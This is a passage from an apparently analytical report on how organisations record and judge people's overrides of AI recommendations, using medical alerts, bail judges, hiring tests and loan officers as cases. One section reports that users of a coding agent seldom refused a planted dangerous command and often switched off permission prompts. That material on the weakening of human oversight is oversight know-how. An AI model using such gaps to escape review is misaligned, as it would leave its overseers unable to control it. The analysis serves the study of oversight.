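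They recommend a short list of codes written for the particular decision, with room for a comment, and this is probably the best arrangement. Use of an "other" option needs to be monitored. Prescribers in Slight and colleagues' sample chose it 98 times and left the text blank 80 times, although the medical notes contained a possible reason in 70 of those 80 cases. If many people choose "other", the list is probably missing something.

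### Reasons that are promises

The blood-pressure alert shows why a reason may need follow-up. It appeared when a primary care doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and uncontrolled blood pressure, and it recommended starting a drug or changing the dose. The doctor had to accept the recommendation, defer it to the next visit, or override it and choose a reason.

The alert fired 1,243 times and doctors overrode it 742 times. The reasons included "will repeat the blood pressure measurement" (283 cases), "will review chart" (188), "will discuss with patient" (179) and "will order different dose" (11). So in 661 of the 742 overrides (89%), the reason was something the doctor intended to do later.

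Samal and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors understood the recommendation and had sound reasons to wait. That is plausible, since the alert could appear before a doctor had met the patient. But they do not report how many doctors took the second reading. A normal second reading would support the override, and a high one followed by a prescription would mean the override only briefly delayed treatment. If nobody measured again, the doctor didn't act on the recommendation, but the log makes this look like a considered clinical decision.

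Slight and colleagues checked 121 overrides in which the prescriber had chosen "will monitor as recommended" and the drug combination was acceptable. The prescriber had carried out the monitoring in only 43 of them (35.5%). The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so others may monitor more often. But the problem could be widespread, because *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, lists promises to monitor or adjust the dose among the most common reasons for overrides.

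A promise therefore needs a due date and a later entry showing whether the person kept it. The right deadline depends on the case. Slight and colleagues allowed three days for a methotrexate test and 12 weeks for a lithium test. Better still, the prescriber could order the test from the alert itself. In nearly all the systems that Wright and colleagues studied, choosing "will monitor" did not order anything.

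### Asking for a reason only when people override

These hospital alerts prompted people for a reason only when they did not follow them. When accepting takes one click, this rule makes accepting the easier choice and probably a more common one, as it did for the workers in Beck and colleagues' study. It also leaves the organization with no record of why people accepted recommendations.

The effect depends on the task, though. At the two US sites that required a reason, prescribers still overrode 90% and 93% of drug-interaction alerts, about the same as the average for all ten sites. Accepting such an alert usually means changing a prescription, which can be more trouble than picking a reason.

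People may also look for a response that needs no explanation. Doctors could defer the blood-pressure alert without giving a reason, and did so 182 times. Samal and colleagues suggest this may have been a workaround, although the doctors may also have been short of time.

One remedy is to ask people for a reason whether they accept or reject a recommendation. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, tested this in a randomized experiment with 129 students at a US university. Each student received eight AI suggestions for improving a draft proposal, four of them deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented references. Students who had to justify each decision adopted 41% of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65% for students who only had to choose. The two groups accepted sound suggestions at similar rates (86% with justification, 81% without). Many of the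 written reasons were superficial, so the benefit may have come partly from having to pause.

Writing reasons for eight suggestions in a class takes far less time than writing them for a full day's work. Even at one minute each, a clerk with 120 cases a day would spend two hours writing reasons. She might soon stop trying to give meaningful ones. Wright and colleagues cite studies in which prescribers who had to type a reason often entered a space or random characters.

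Sampling would reduce the work. If organization A asked for reasons for all 500 overrides and a random 5% of its 9,500 acceptances, it would collect 975 reasons instead of 10,000. But overriding would still take more effort than accepting in most cases. Sampling 5% of both would remove the imbalance but produce only about 25 reasons for overrides, too few to show much about their causes.

A reasonable compromise is to record a one-click code for every decision and a written reason for a random sample. The codes for acceptance should include "checked against the file" and "relied on past results for this kind of case", since both are consistent with informed trust. They should also include "did not check", though few people will choose it if managers can use it against them. No study described here tested this combination.

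Staff should know before they decide that they may have to explain their decision. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) warns that a reason given after a decision, to an audience whose expectations are known, can easily become a rationalization. It argues that people should give their reasons as part of the decision, whether they follow a recommendation or depart from it.

### Telling agreement from copying

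An organization that records a reason for every acceptance may still not know whether someone reached the system's answer independently or copied it. In *Recursive Organization Improvement*, Wang (2026) uses a model of two AI agents to show that final decisions alone may not be enough to tell.

The same arithmetic applies to a system and a clerk who each get 10% of yes/no cases wrong. Suppose one clerk copies the recommendation 80% of the time and otherwise judges independently. Another never copies, but in 80% of cases something they share, such as a misleading document, makes the clerk and the system both right or both wrong. Their results look identical until the organization hides the recommendation:

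| | Clerk who copies | Clerk who shares the system's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with recommendation visible | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Wrong recommendations the clerk disagrees with when they are visible | 18% | 18% |
| Agreement with recommendation hidden | 82% | 96.4% |
| Wrong recommendations the clerk disagrees with when they are hidden | 90% | 18% |

The organization can help the first clerk by having her decide before she sees the recommendation. That would not help the second clerk, who needs better documents or another source of information.

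Copying can also make a review process look more reliable while increasing its errors. In another of Wang's examples, three AI reviewers vote on a proposal from a fourth agent. As the chance that a reviewer copies the proposal rises from zero to 80%, the rate of unanimous agreement rises from 69.1% to 91.2%, and the error rate of the majority decision rises from 3.52% to 9.64%.

Agreement can also make a system look more influential than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who would make some default decision without the algorithm. A recommendation can change the decision only if it differs from that default, so some agreement would have happened anyway. An organization can't tell which agreement the recommendation caused unless it knows what the person would have decided alone.

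In the loan record, the officer was ready to approve €12,000 before she saw the system's recommendation to refuse. She then approved €8,000, a third less, perhaps because of the recommendation. If the record had left out her initial judgement, she would appear simply to have resisted the system.

An initial judgement is useful only if the person made it before learning the AI's recommendation. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) models anchoring, the pull of an answer or number already seen, as affecting only people who see the recommendation before they judge. The software should therefore lock the initial judgement before it displays the recommendation. Timestamps alone aren't enough because, as Wang points out, when someone published a review doesn't show who had read it. A clerk might also have heard the recommendation from a colleague. A random sample of cases is enough, which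 limits the time spent recording initial judgements and the effect on how people work.

### When an override is hard to define

When a clerk edits an AI draft, it is not obvious whether to record an acceptance or an override. A workable rule is to count an edit as an override if it changes a fact, a conclusion or what the recipient has to do. Counting changed words would be misleading, because a clerk can rewrite three clumsy sentences in a refusal letter without changing its substance, while deleting the word "not" may reverse it. The office should keep both the original and edited drafts so that it can apply a different rule later. If a draft contains several suggestions, the office should also record the response to each one.

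When someone changes a recommended amount, the record should include both the recommended and final figures. With only a "changed" label, a loan cut from €12,000 to €11,900 would look the same as one cut to €1,000.

Ignored advice may not be recorded. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* describes sentencing guidelines in Virginia under which a ticked box recommended alternative punishment for low-risk defendants. Judges did not have to give written reasons for ignoring the box, because doing so kept the sentence within the guidelines range. By the definition used here, a judge who did not follow the recommendation overrode it only if they had seen the box, so a system should log whether the person opened the recommendation. It should also count deferrals separately until somebody makes a final decision.

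Workarounds can make an acceptance look like an override. Some of the US hospital systems did not let prescribers stop an existing drug from within the alert, so a prescriber who agreed with the warning had to override it and then cancel that drug elsewhere. With the blood-pressure alert, the opposite happened: doctors often accepted a recommended order but never signed it. Yet patients were more likely to get a signed order in line with the alert's recommendations if their doctors saw the alert than if they did not (49.9% versus 34.6%), partly because doctors placed orders outside the alert. An organization should therefore compare the recommendation with the final action rather than with the response recorded in the alert.

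AI agents complicate the count further because they propose actions one after another, and users can approve many of them in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the plans it presented. A single override rate would hide this difference. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, and it acknowledges that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands.

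Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.

Many agent actions run without a person reviewing them. Anthropic says that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which the agent runs directly on the computer. People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and experienced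 users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

For agents, an override should include refusing an action, changing a plan, interrupting the agent and undoing what it did. A standing permission is also a decision, so the organization should record who gave it, what it covers and which actions later ran under it. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 900 run under a standing permission, and the user refuses 3 of the other 100. The user has overridden 3% of the actions they saw, but only 0.3% of all the proposed actions. The organization needs both figures, because the 3% alone wouldn't show that nobody looked at 900 of the actions before they ran.

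## Judging whether overrides were right

Once an organization has recorded the recommendation, the final decision and the outcome, it can work out whether an override helped. An override helped if it led to a better result than the recommendation would have, even if the result was still poor.

### The override score

To compare the two results, an organization needs a measure of loss, meaning the harm a decision does, counted in errors, euros or whatever else matters in the work. Each override then gets a score:

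override score = loss from following the recommendation − loss from the actual decision

The average over all overrides is positive if people improved on the system and negative if they made things worse.

Suppose a system forecasts sales of 100 units, a planner raises the forecast to 120, and the shop sells 115. The override reduces the error from 15 to 5, so it scores 10. If she had raised the forecast to 140, she would have been right that the system's forecast was too low, but the error would have grown to 25 and the override would have scored −10.

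The score depends on how the organization measures loss. If an unsold unit costs €1 and a missing unit costs €4, stocking 100 units would have cost €60 in lost sales, while stocking 140 would have cost €25 in leftovers. The exaggerated adjustment now gets a score of €35, the difference between the two costs.

Companies that forecast demand use a similar measure, forecast value added, which is the change in accuracy from one step in the forecasting process. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies with actual outcomes. In three of the companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, but small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones. A single average for each company would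 not have shown these differences by size and direction. Perhaps planners make large changes when they know something specific, such as a coming promotion, and small ones out of habit.

### What each error costs

In organization A, 200 of the 500 overrides corrected a wrong recommendation and 300 replaced a right one. If all errors are equally harmful, the overrides added a net 100 errors, for an average score of −0.2. But if accepting a wrong recommendation does five times as much harm as replacing a right one, the 200 corrections prevented 1,000 units of harm and the other 300 overrides caused 300, for a net reduction of 700 units.

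| | Organization A | Organization B |
|---|---|---|
| All errors cost 1 unit | 100 units lost | 400 units saved |
| Accepting a wrong recommendation costs 5 units, replacing a right one costs 1 | 700 units saved | 2,200 units saved |

If accepting a wrong recommendation does r times as much harm as replacing a right one, overrides reduce total harm when more than 1/(1 + r) of them are right. That threshold is half when the two harms are equal and one in six when r is five. A's overrides are right 40% of the time, so they reduce total harm if r is above 1.5.

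A ratio of five to one needs justification. A wrong payment costs the same whether the clerk or the software proposed it, so the ratio makes sense only if the errors differ in kind. For example, A's system might mostly err by clearing fraudulent claims, while its staff mostly err by holding up honest ones for a week. The organization should set these costs before it sees the results. Otherwise, anyone who wants A's overrides to look good can choose a ratio above 1.5.

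### Luck and small samples

A single outcome rarely shows whether an override was right, because a sensible loan can default and a reckless one can be repaid. Reviewers learn more from groups of similar cases. Suppose officers approve 200 applicants whom the system recommended refusing because it estimated their risk of default at 20%. If only 24 of them (12%) default, the officers probably noticed something the system didn't account for.

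Even when reviewers can tell which overrides were right, a small sample leaves a lot of doubt about how good an officer's overrides are. If 12 of her 20 overrides were right, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 39% to 78%. If a wrong override does as much harm as a right one prevents, she could be doing harm overall or could be very good at overriding. If 120 of 200 were right, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%. But an officer who decides ten cases a day and overrides 5% of them needs 400 working days to make 200 overrides.

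Ranking people on a small number of overrides mostly rewards luck. If 25 officers each make 20 overrides, and each override has a 50% chance of being right, there is about a 41% chance that at least one officer will be right 15 or more times. Most organizations will have enough data to score teams or kinds of case long before they can score individuals.

### When nobody can see the outcome

A bank learns whether an approved applicant repays, but not whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes the same problem in criminal courts, where nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

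Refused applicants may not have behaved like approved applicants with the same score, because the officer may have refused them for reasons the score doesn't reflect. Suppose an officer sees 100 applicants with the same score, approves 80 and refuses 20. If eight of the 80 default, a bank that assumes the same 10% rate for the refused applicants would expect two of them to have defaulted and conclude that she was too strict. But if she refused those 20 because their payslips looked forged, perhaps 12 of them would have defaulted, and the bank's data would not show the difference.

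The bank could instead calculate the best and worst cases, in which none or all of the 20 would have defaulted. This avoids a doubtful assumption, but the range may include almost every possibility. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) applied this method to data on bail judges and found that anywhere from 0% to 98% of them could be doing worse than the algorithm.

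Scoring only the visible outcomes would also encourage officers to refuse too many loans, because they would soon notice that only the loans they approve can count against them.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

The most direct way to find out whether refused applicants would have repaid is to lend to some of them. Suppose a bank's officers have refused 1,000 applicants whom the system recommended. The bank lends to 100 of them, chosen at random, and nine default. If a repaid loan earns €500 and a default costs €4,000, the 100 loans earn a net €9,500. Refusing such applicants therefore loses the bank an average of €95 each, so these overrides score −€95.

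Even then, the bank could not be sure that the refusals were a mistake. The 95% confidence interval for the default rate runs from about 5% to 16%, which includes the rate of about 11% at which lending stops being profitable. The test is also valid only if officers can't remove the worst applicants from the draw and the bank treats these borrowers like any others. A bank can risk its own money this way, although borrowers who default suffer too. A court could hardly run the same test, because it would have to release people at random after a judge had called them dangerous.

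Courts can, however, randomize whether the judge sees a recommendation, as Imai and colleagues did in the trial that found little overall effect on judges' decisions. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes it as the first real-world randomized trial of its kind, to its authors' knowledge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial covered 1,891 cases, that judges who saw the recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and that these judges' error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who saw none.

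That result doesn't show whether the judges were right to override the other 30%, because good and bad overrides may have cancelled each other out. In a separate analysis, Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judges' unaided decisions with the recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the recommendations had the higher error rate and appeared to include cash bail too often. Judges in that court may therefore have had good reason to override some of the harsher recommendations.

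### Comparing people who receive similar cases

An organization can sometimes learn about missing outcomes without an experiment, because some people are more lenient than others. Suppose two loan officers each receive 1,000 applications at random from the same pool. One approves 950 and the other 750, and 8% of each officer's borrowers default. Since the default rates are the same, the stricter officer's 200 extra refusals did not pick out riskier applicants.

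Angelova and colleagues used this logic to study 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant on factors such as age and criminal record, and recommended detaining about 16% of them. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Roughly half of the overrides therefore kept someone in jail whom the algorithm recommended releasing, so there is no record of how those defendants would have behaved if released.

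The judges worked rotating shifts, so it was close to chance which judge a defendant got. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's release rate with the rate of misconduct among the defendants that judge released. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ended. The researchers fitted a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimate of how much misconduct there would have been if every defendant had gone free. They repeated this for the defendants below each of a series of risk scores. They could then calculate, for each judge:

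skill gap = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

Keeping the release rate the same separates skill from leniency. A judge who wants to release more people than the algorithm recommends, but agrees with it about who is riskiest, has a gap of zero. Her leniency would still raise or lower her override score, depending on how much weight the organization had given to each kind of error.

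On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had picked people at random. The 69% estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. But the overall figures also suggest that the judges did worse than random selection. The judges detained 17% of defendants, and 15.9% of those they released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released.

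The cost of these mistakes depends on whether the court wants to prevent more offences or detain fewer people. Angelova and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm choose whom to release, while keeping the judges' existing release rates, would prevent about 300 offences a year, worth about $2.8 million. Releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year, worth about $58 million in earnings and government benefits.

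The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. Even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were generally too imprecise to grade individuals reliably, but the differences between judges were not just luck. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after the researchers allowed for statistical noise.

The method assumes that judges receive similar cases, that the fitted line holds beyond the most lenient judge, and that judges are trying to achieve what the researchers measure. Angelova and colleagues checked the second assumption by extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and using best and worst cases for everyone else. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

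The third assumption is more reasonable for bail than for most work, because the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Arrests are an imperfect measure of that risk, since they depend partly on how actively the police look for crime, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates. A judge deciding a sentence also has to consider punishment and deterrence, and a loan officer may approve a weak applicant to keep her family as customers. Researchers call such unmeasured aims omitted payoffs, and a review that ignores them will record some deliberate choices as mistakes.

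*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) compared hiring managers at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. A manager's exception rate was the number of exceptions divided by the most the manager could have made with those applicants. The average rate was 22%.

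After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers made about 91,000 hires. Hires stayed in the job 6–7% less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. Staying longer was valuable because half of all hires left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. The firms had output data for about a quarter of hires. These data showed no sign that exceptions raised output per hour, so they don't suggest that managers were choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster.

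The managers did not receive applicants at random, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location and adjusted for the size and test results of their applicant pools. More seriously, the researchers could not see job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have overridden the test. The results held when the researchers looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where it is less likely that every green applicant turned down the job.

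Hoffman and colleagues also partly worked around the selective labels problem. Some applicants whom a manager passed over were hired there in a later month, so the researchers could see how long they stayed. Among these applicants, greens stayed roughly 14% longer and yellows roughly 12% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them. Greens also stayed about 4% longer than yellows chosen ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to rely on. The comparison assumes that the passed-over applicants were available when the manager chose someone else, and that they resemble the applicants who were never hired.

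### Asking an expert panel

When outcomes are missing or take years to appear, an organization can ask experts whether the AI's recommendation or the final decision was better. The experts should have the same information as the original decision-maker and see the two options side by side, unlabelled. If they know which was which, they may defer to a senior colleague or favour the human over the machine. They also shouldn't know how the case turned out, because a bad result can make a reasonable decision look careless.

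This method assumes that the file contains what the experts need and that they know the right answer. It also depends heavily on their criteria, as the 23 studies reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* show. Reviewers in those studies, usually pharmacists or doctors, judged whether prescribers had been right to override medication alerts. The share of overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, and some results for single kinds of alert were lower still. In one intensive-care study, reviewers approved none of the overrides of drug-interaction alerts, while in another they approved 82%.

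Reviewers within the same study usually agreed with each other. The review reports kappa scores, which measure agreement beyond chance, of 0.79 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. But people who apply the same checklist can agree closely even if the checklist is wrong. The reviewers also saw and judged the prescribers' stated reasons for overriding. They could accept "will monitor as recommended" as a good reason, although Slight and colleagues found that prescribers who gave it often didn't do the monitoring.

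Only five of the 23 studies examined whether patients came to harm. All five linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug events, which suggests that the reviewers' criteria reflected real risks to patients. The other 18 show only whether a reviewer found an override acceptable.

Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, also used experts to decide which diagnoses were right. Thirteen hospital doctors, from junior residents to professors, diagnosed 100 ear images. Three months later they did so again, this time seeing an AI's answers. The AI chose the right main diagnosis from three possible answers for 95% of the images.

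In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's. The doctors then accepted the AI's answer 395 times and were right in 95.9% of those cases. They rejected it 104 times and were right in 31.7% of those cases. Junior residents were right in 16.7% of their rejections, compared with 42.3% for professors and 46.7% for senior residents.

The harm from overriding is the difference between the AI's accuracy and the doctors' on the 104 readings where they overrode it. The published counts imply that the AI was right in 64 to 69 of these, while the doctors were right in 33. Overriding therefore lost a net 31 to 36 correct diagnoses, an average score of about −0.3 per override. The gap between 95.9% and 31.7% doesn't measure this harm, because an accepted answer is right whenever the AI is.

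These results depend on who decided what was correct. Two ear specialists labelled every image, and Yi and colleagues kept only the images on which the two agreed. This removed many of the hard cases, where a doctor might have had the best grounds for rejecting the AI. The AI's training images were labelled through the same process, so it scored well on the test by reproducing the specialists' judgements. If both specialists tended to make the same mistake, the AI could learn it, and a doctor who avoided it would be marked wrong.

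The rate at which AI and experts agree can also change without any change in the quality of their decisions. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* (Liu, Wang and He, 2026) reviews studies that compared AI recommendations with those of hospital cancer boards. In one study of 179 colon cancer patients, the AI and the board agreed on 70.4% of cases when there were three treatment options. When the researchers sorted the same recommendations into only two categories, further treatment or observation, agreement rose to 91.1%.

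Liu and colleagues warn that a board's agreement or disagreement with an AI does not show whether the AI is right, because boards are short of time, have biases and often differ from one another. But boards sometimes had good reasons to overrule the AI, based on information that nobody had given it, such as a patient's other illnesses or wishes. Liu and colleagues recommend looking at survival, side effects and quality of life instead.

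### Why the results differ

Some studies find mostly good overrides and others mostly bad ones, partly because some systems are wrong much more often than others. The ear doctors, like A's staff, were fairly good at spotting errors but saw far more right answers than wrong ones. In the 499 cases where they first disagreed with the AI, it was right nearly 450 times. The counts imply that in those cases they rejected about 70% of its wrong answers and about 15% of its right ones. Many medication alerts, by contrast, warn of dangers that hardly matter for the patient, so a prescriber can override most alerts and usually be right.

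People also differ in how much information they have that the system lacks. The ear doctors typically spent three seconds on a single still image and had no patient to examine. The bail judges generally made their decisions before the hearing, using a written report. Prescribers often know the patient and can consult the medical record. But extra information doesn't guarantee better overrides. Hiring managers could draw on interviews and résumés, yet those who overrode the test more often made worse hires.

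Medical studies cited by Angelova and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether doctors and patients are right to depart from guidelines. Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from the guidelines for one heart condition were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment. Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more.

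The studies also used very different tests. A prescriber passed if a reviewer accepted her reason, while a bail judge had to choose better than an algorithm. Many of the judges would probably have passed the prescribers' test, because they could have cited a good-sounding reason from the report.

Even two studies of bail judges can appear to contradict each other because they count different things. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges do worse than an algorithm. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an estimate by Rambachan, based on different data, that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Both estimates could be true of the same court, since the 20% is a minimum.

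An organization can't tell whether overrides were right from the override rate alone. Hiring managers who made more overrides got worse results, but Angelova and colleagues found no significant link between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they did. A manager who told the judges to override less would have had no evidence that she was restraining the right judges.

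## Finding out why people overrode

An organization may know that its overrides do harm and still not know what to change. Suppose two loan officers each approve an applicant whom the system recommended refusing, and both applicants default. The first officer relied on a forged employment contract, while the second ignores the system out of habit. Better document checks would have prevented only the first officer's bad loan.

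Good overrides need an explanation too. If an officer notices that the software read a missing income as zero, the same fault has probably produced bad recommendations that her colleagues accepted.

*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) argues that hospitals are wrong to treat overrides as noise. A clinician who weighs a recommendation against what she knows about the patient, and then acts differently, has shown which of two actions an expert prefers. Developers train language models on similar comparisons, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. This argument holds for clinicians who weighed the recommendation. But a nurse may dismiss an alert because she thinks it is the pharmacist's job, and a system trained on her response would learn a medical preference that she never expressed. An organization therefore needs to know why people overrode before it uses their overrides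 to change anything.

### Six causes and the patterns they leave

It helps to sort causes by the response they call for, because causes that need the same repair don't need separate labels.

| Cause | Pattern in the record | Check that confirms it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong input or broken logic | Overrides share a data field, a software version or a start date | Recalculate the recommendation from the source data | Repair the system |
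| Changed environment | Overrides jump on a date when nobody changed the software | Look for a change in policy, staffing or clients around that date | Update or retire the recommendation |
| Facts the system lacks | Many people override the same kind of case | Look for the fact in files from before the decision, in accepted cases as well as overridden ones | Supply the fact, or leave such cases to people |
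| A goal the system does not pursue | Overrides lean in one direction, even where the system predicts well | Compare what the system predicts with what staff have to decide | Settle which goal comes first |
| A recommendation that nobody can carry out | Overrides cluster at one site or one step in the work | Try to carry it out there | Change the recommendation or remove the obstacle |
| Habit, prejudice or distrust | Overrides cluster around certain people, or differ between groups with similar cases | Compare people who receive similar cases | Feedback, training or supervision |

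These patterns can mislead a reviewer who looks only at the overrides. Suppose a bank's North branch overrides 230 of 2,500 recommendations (9.2%) and its South branch overrides 95 of 2,500 (3.8%). Staff in both branches override 20% of recommendations about self-employed applicants and 2% of the rest, but North has 1,000 self-employed applicants and South has 250. A manager who sees only the totals might wrongly suspect that North's staff distrust the system. The cause is probably how the system handles irregular income, and retraining North's staff would waste time.

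Even a real cluster of overrides may have several possible explanations. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI agent that investigated security alerts and drafted reports for human analysts. The analysts kept some or all of the draft text in 98 of 108 reports, but in 34 they replaced the agent's proposed action with a recommendation to take no action. They did this for 24 of the 40 findings the agent had labeled uncertain and 10 of the 30 it had labeled malicious. They may have known that the suspicious activity was harmless, wanted to spare somebody unnecessary work, or been in the habit of closing uncertain cases. The figures don't distinguish between these explanations, so somebody would have to examine the 34 reports or ask the analysts.

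The causes can also overlap. One hospital rule reminded doctors to check the blood level of ciclosporin, a drug that suppresses the immune system, in patients who were only using it as eye drops. The rule worked as written, but its author had not considered how patients took the drug. This mistake could count as broken logic or as a missing fact. The distinction hardly matters here, because the fact was already in the patient's record and the rule only had to use it. A rule can't use a fact that exists only in a doctor's conversation with the patient.

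An override may look like resistance when nobody could have carried out the recommendation. Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, describe an alert that asked doctors to restore a patient's "primary team" if someone had removed it. A doctor at a small hospital complained that the alert was no help. The reviewers contacted the doctor and learned that the hospital didn't assign patients to primary teams, so they turned the alert off there. Some doctors who overrode the blood-pressure alert studied by Samal and colleagues commented that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug.

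### Mayo Clinic's review of 1,500 alerts

Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, looked for the causes of overrides across about 1,500 different alerts that interrupted its staff between January and June 2023. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small team screened the alerts, took the worst ones to an expert panel and then investigated one in depth. The team counted an override whenever someone neither accepted nor acknowledged an alert, so the count may include people who closed an alert and did the task later. It leaves out warnings about drug interactions and drug allergies.

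The team ranked the alerts by how often they fired and looked for any whose frequency had at least doubled or halved. It then repeated the ranking after narrowing the data by hospital, profession and department. Both methods identified the same alerts. The first was easier to explain, but the second also showed who was overriding alerts and where.

Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode these about 95% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest. Eight of the eleven had been stable throughout the six months, and the other three had risen sharply.

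The team showed its findings to a panel of more than thirty people, including doctors, nurses, pharmacists, managers and technical staff, and asked them why the hospital needed each alert, why people overrode it and whether it needed more work. The panel attributed three of the eight stable alerts to poor design, four to regulatory requirements and one to overlapping work. The most overridden alert reminded doctors to verify the medicines a patient took at home. It appeared if a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished with it, and staff overrode it 99% of the time.

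A panel like this is quick because it can cover many alerts in one session. But its members are explaining other people's decisions, and Al Wahsh and colleagues acknowledge that the experts couldn't give precise details. "Regulatory" is also a weak explanation, because it explains why the hospital has the alert, not why a nurse dismisses it. One of the four regulatory alerts prompted nurses to complete blood-transfusion records, and they dismissed it because they couldn't meet some of the requirements during the patient's visit.

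One of the three alerts with rising overrides warned staff that a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. Its overrides rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to make up almost 10% of all overrides. The panel wasn't familiar with the alert, so the team set up two focus groups. A technical group found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software during the period. A second group, which included managers and clinicians from the site, discussed what the alert was for and why people overrode it.

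The second group found several causes. Around the time of the rise, Mayo had stopped requiring masks against COVID-19 except around high-risk patients. The alert had also originally been designed for infection-control administrators, who wanted a list of patients to follow up, but a later change made it interrupt nurses and doctors as well. Nurses at the site felt this monitoring was outside their job. Many of them were new, and their patients and infection rules were more complicated than elsewhere.

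A rise in overrides can mean that people have become less willing to follow an alert or that they see it more often. The three alerts with rising overrides had an average override rate of 95.3%, almost the same as the stable ones, so people were probably seeing them more often. Nurses had probably been dismissing the isolation alert all along, and the new masking policy made the problem large enough for someone to notice.

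Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the alert only to infection-control administrators, without interrupting them. Retraining nurses to obey it would have left the underlying mistake in place. The diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on timing and what people said in focus groups. Al Wahsh and colleagues write that the hospital made improvements, but they give no before-and-after figures to show whether overrides fell.

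### Errors that child-welfare workers corrected

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from county records to predict whether a child will later be removed from home or become the subject of another report. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the software labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without investigating.

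Some time after the launch, many scores turned out to have been wrong. Database queries were returning zeros for parts of a family's history, so the software was calculating scores from false inputs. Most of the errors were small, but some changed whether a case got the mandatory label. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores workers saw with recalculated ones. It covers 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

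Workers investigated 66% of all cases that the software labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. So they overrode 43% of the false labels, despite the extra step.

Comparing cases with the same displayed score is more revealing. If workers had relied only on the score, they would have investigated these cases at the same rate whether or not the score was right. Among cases shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. After a visit to the family, social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the others. The workers were much worse at spotting scores that were too high, except among the highest displayed scores.

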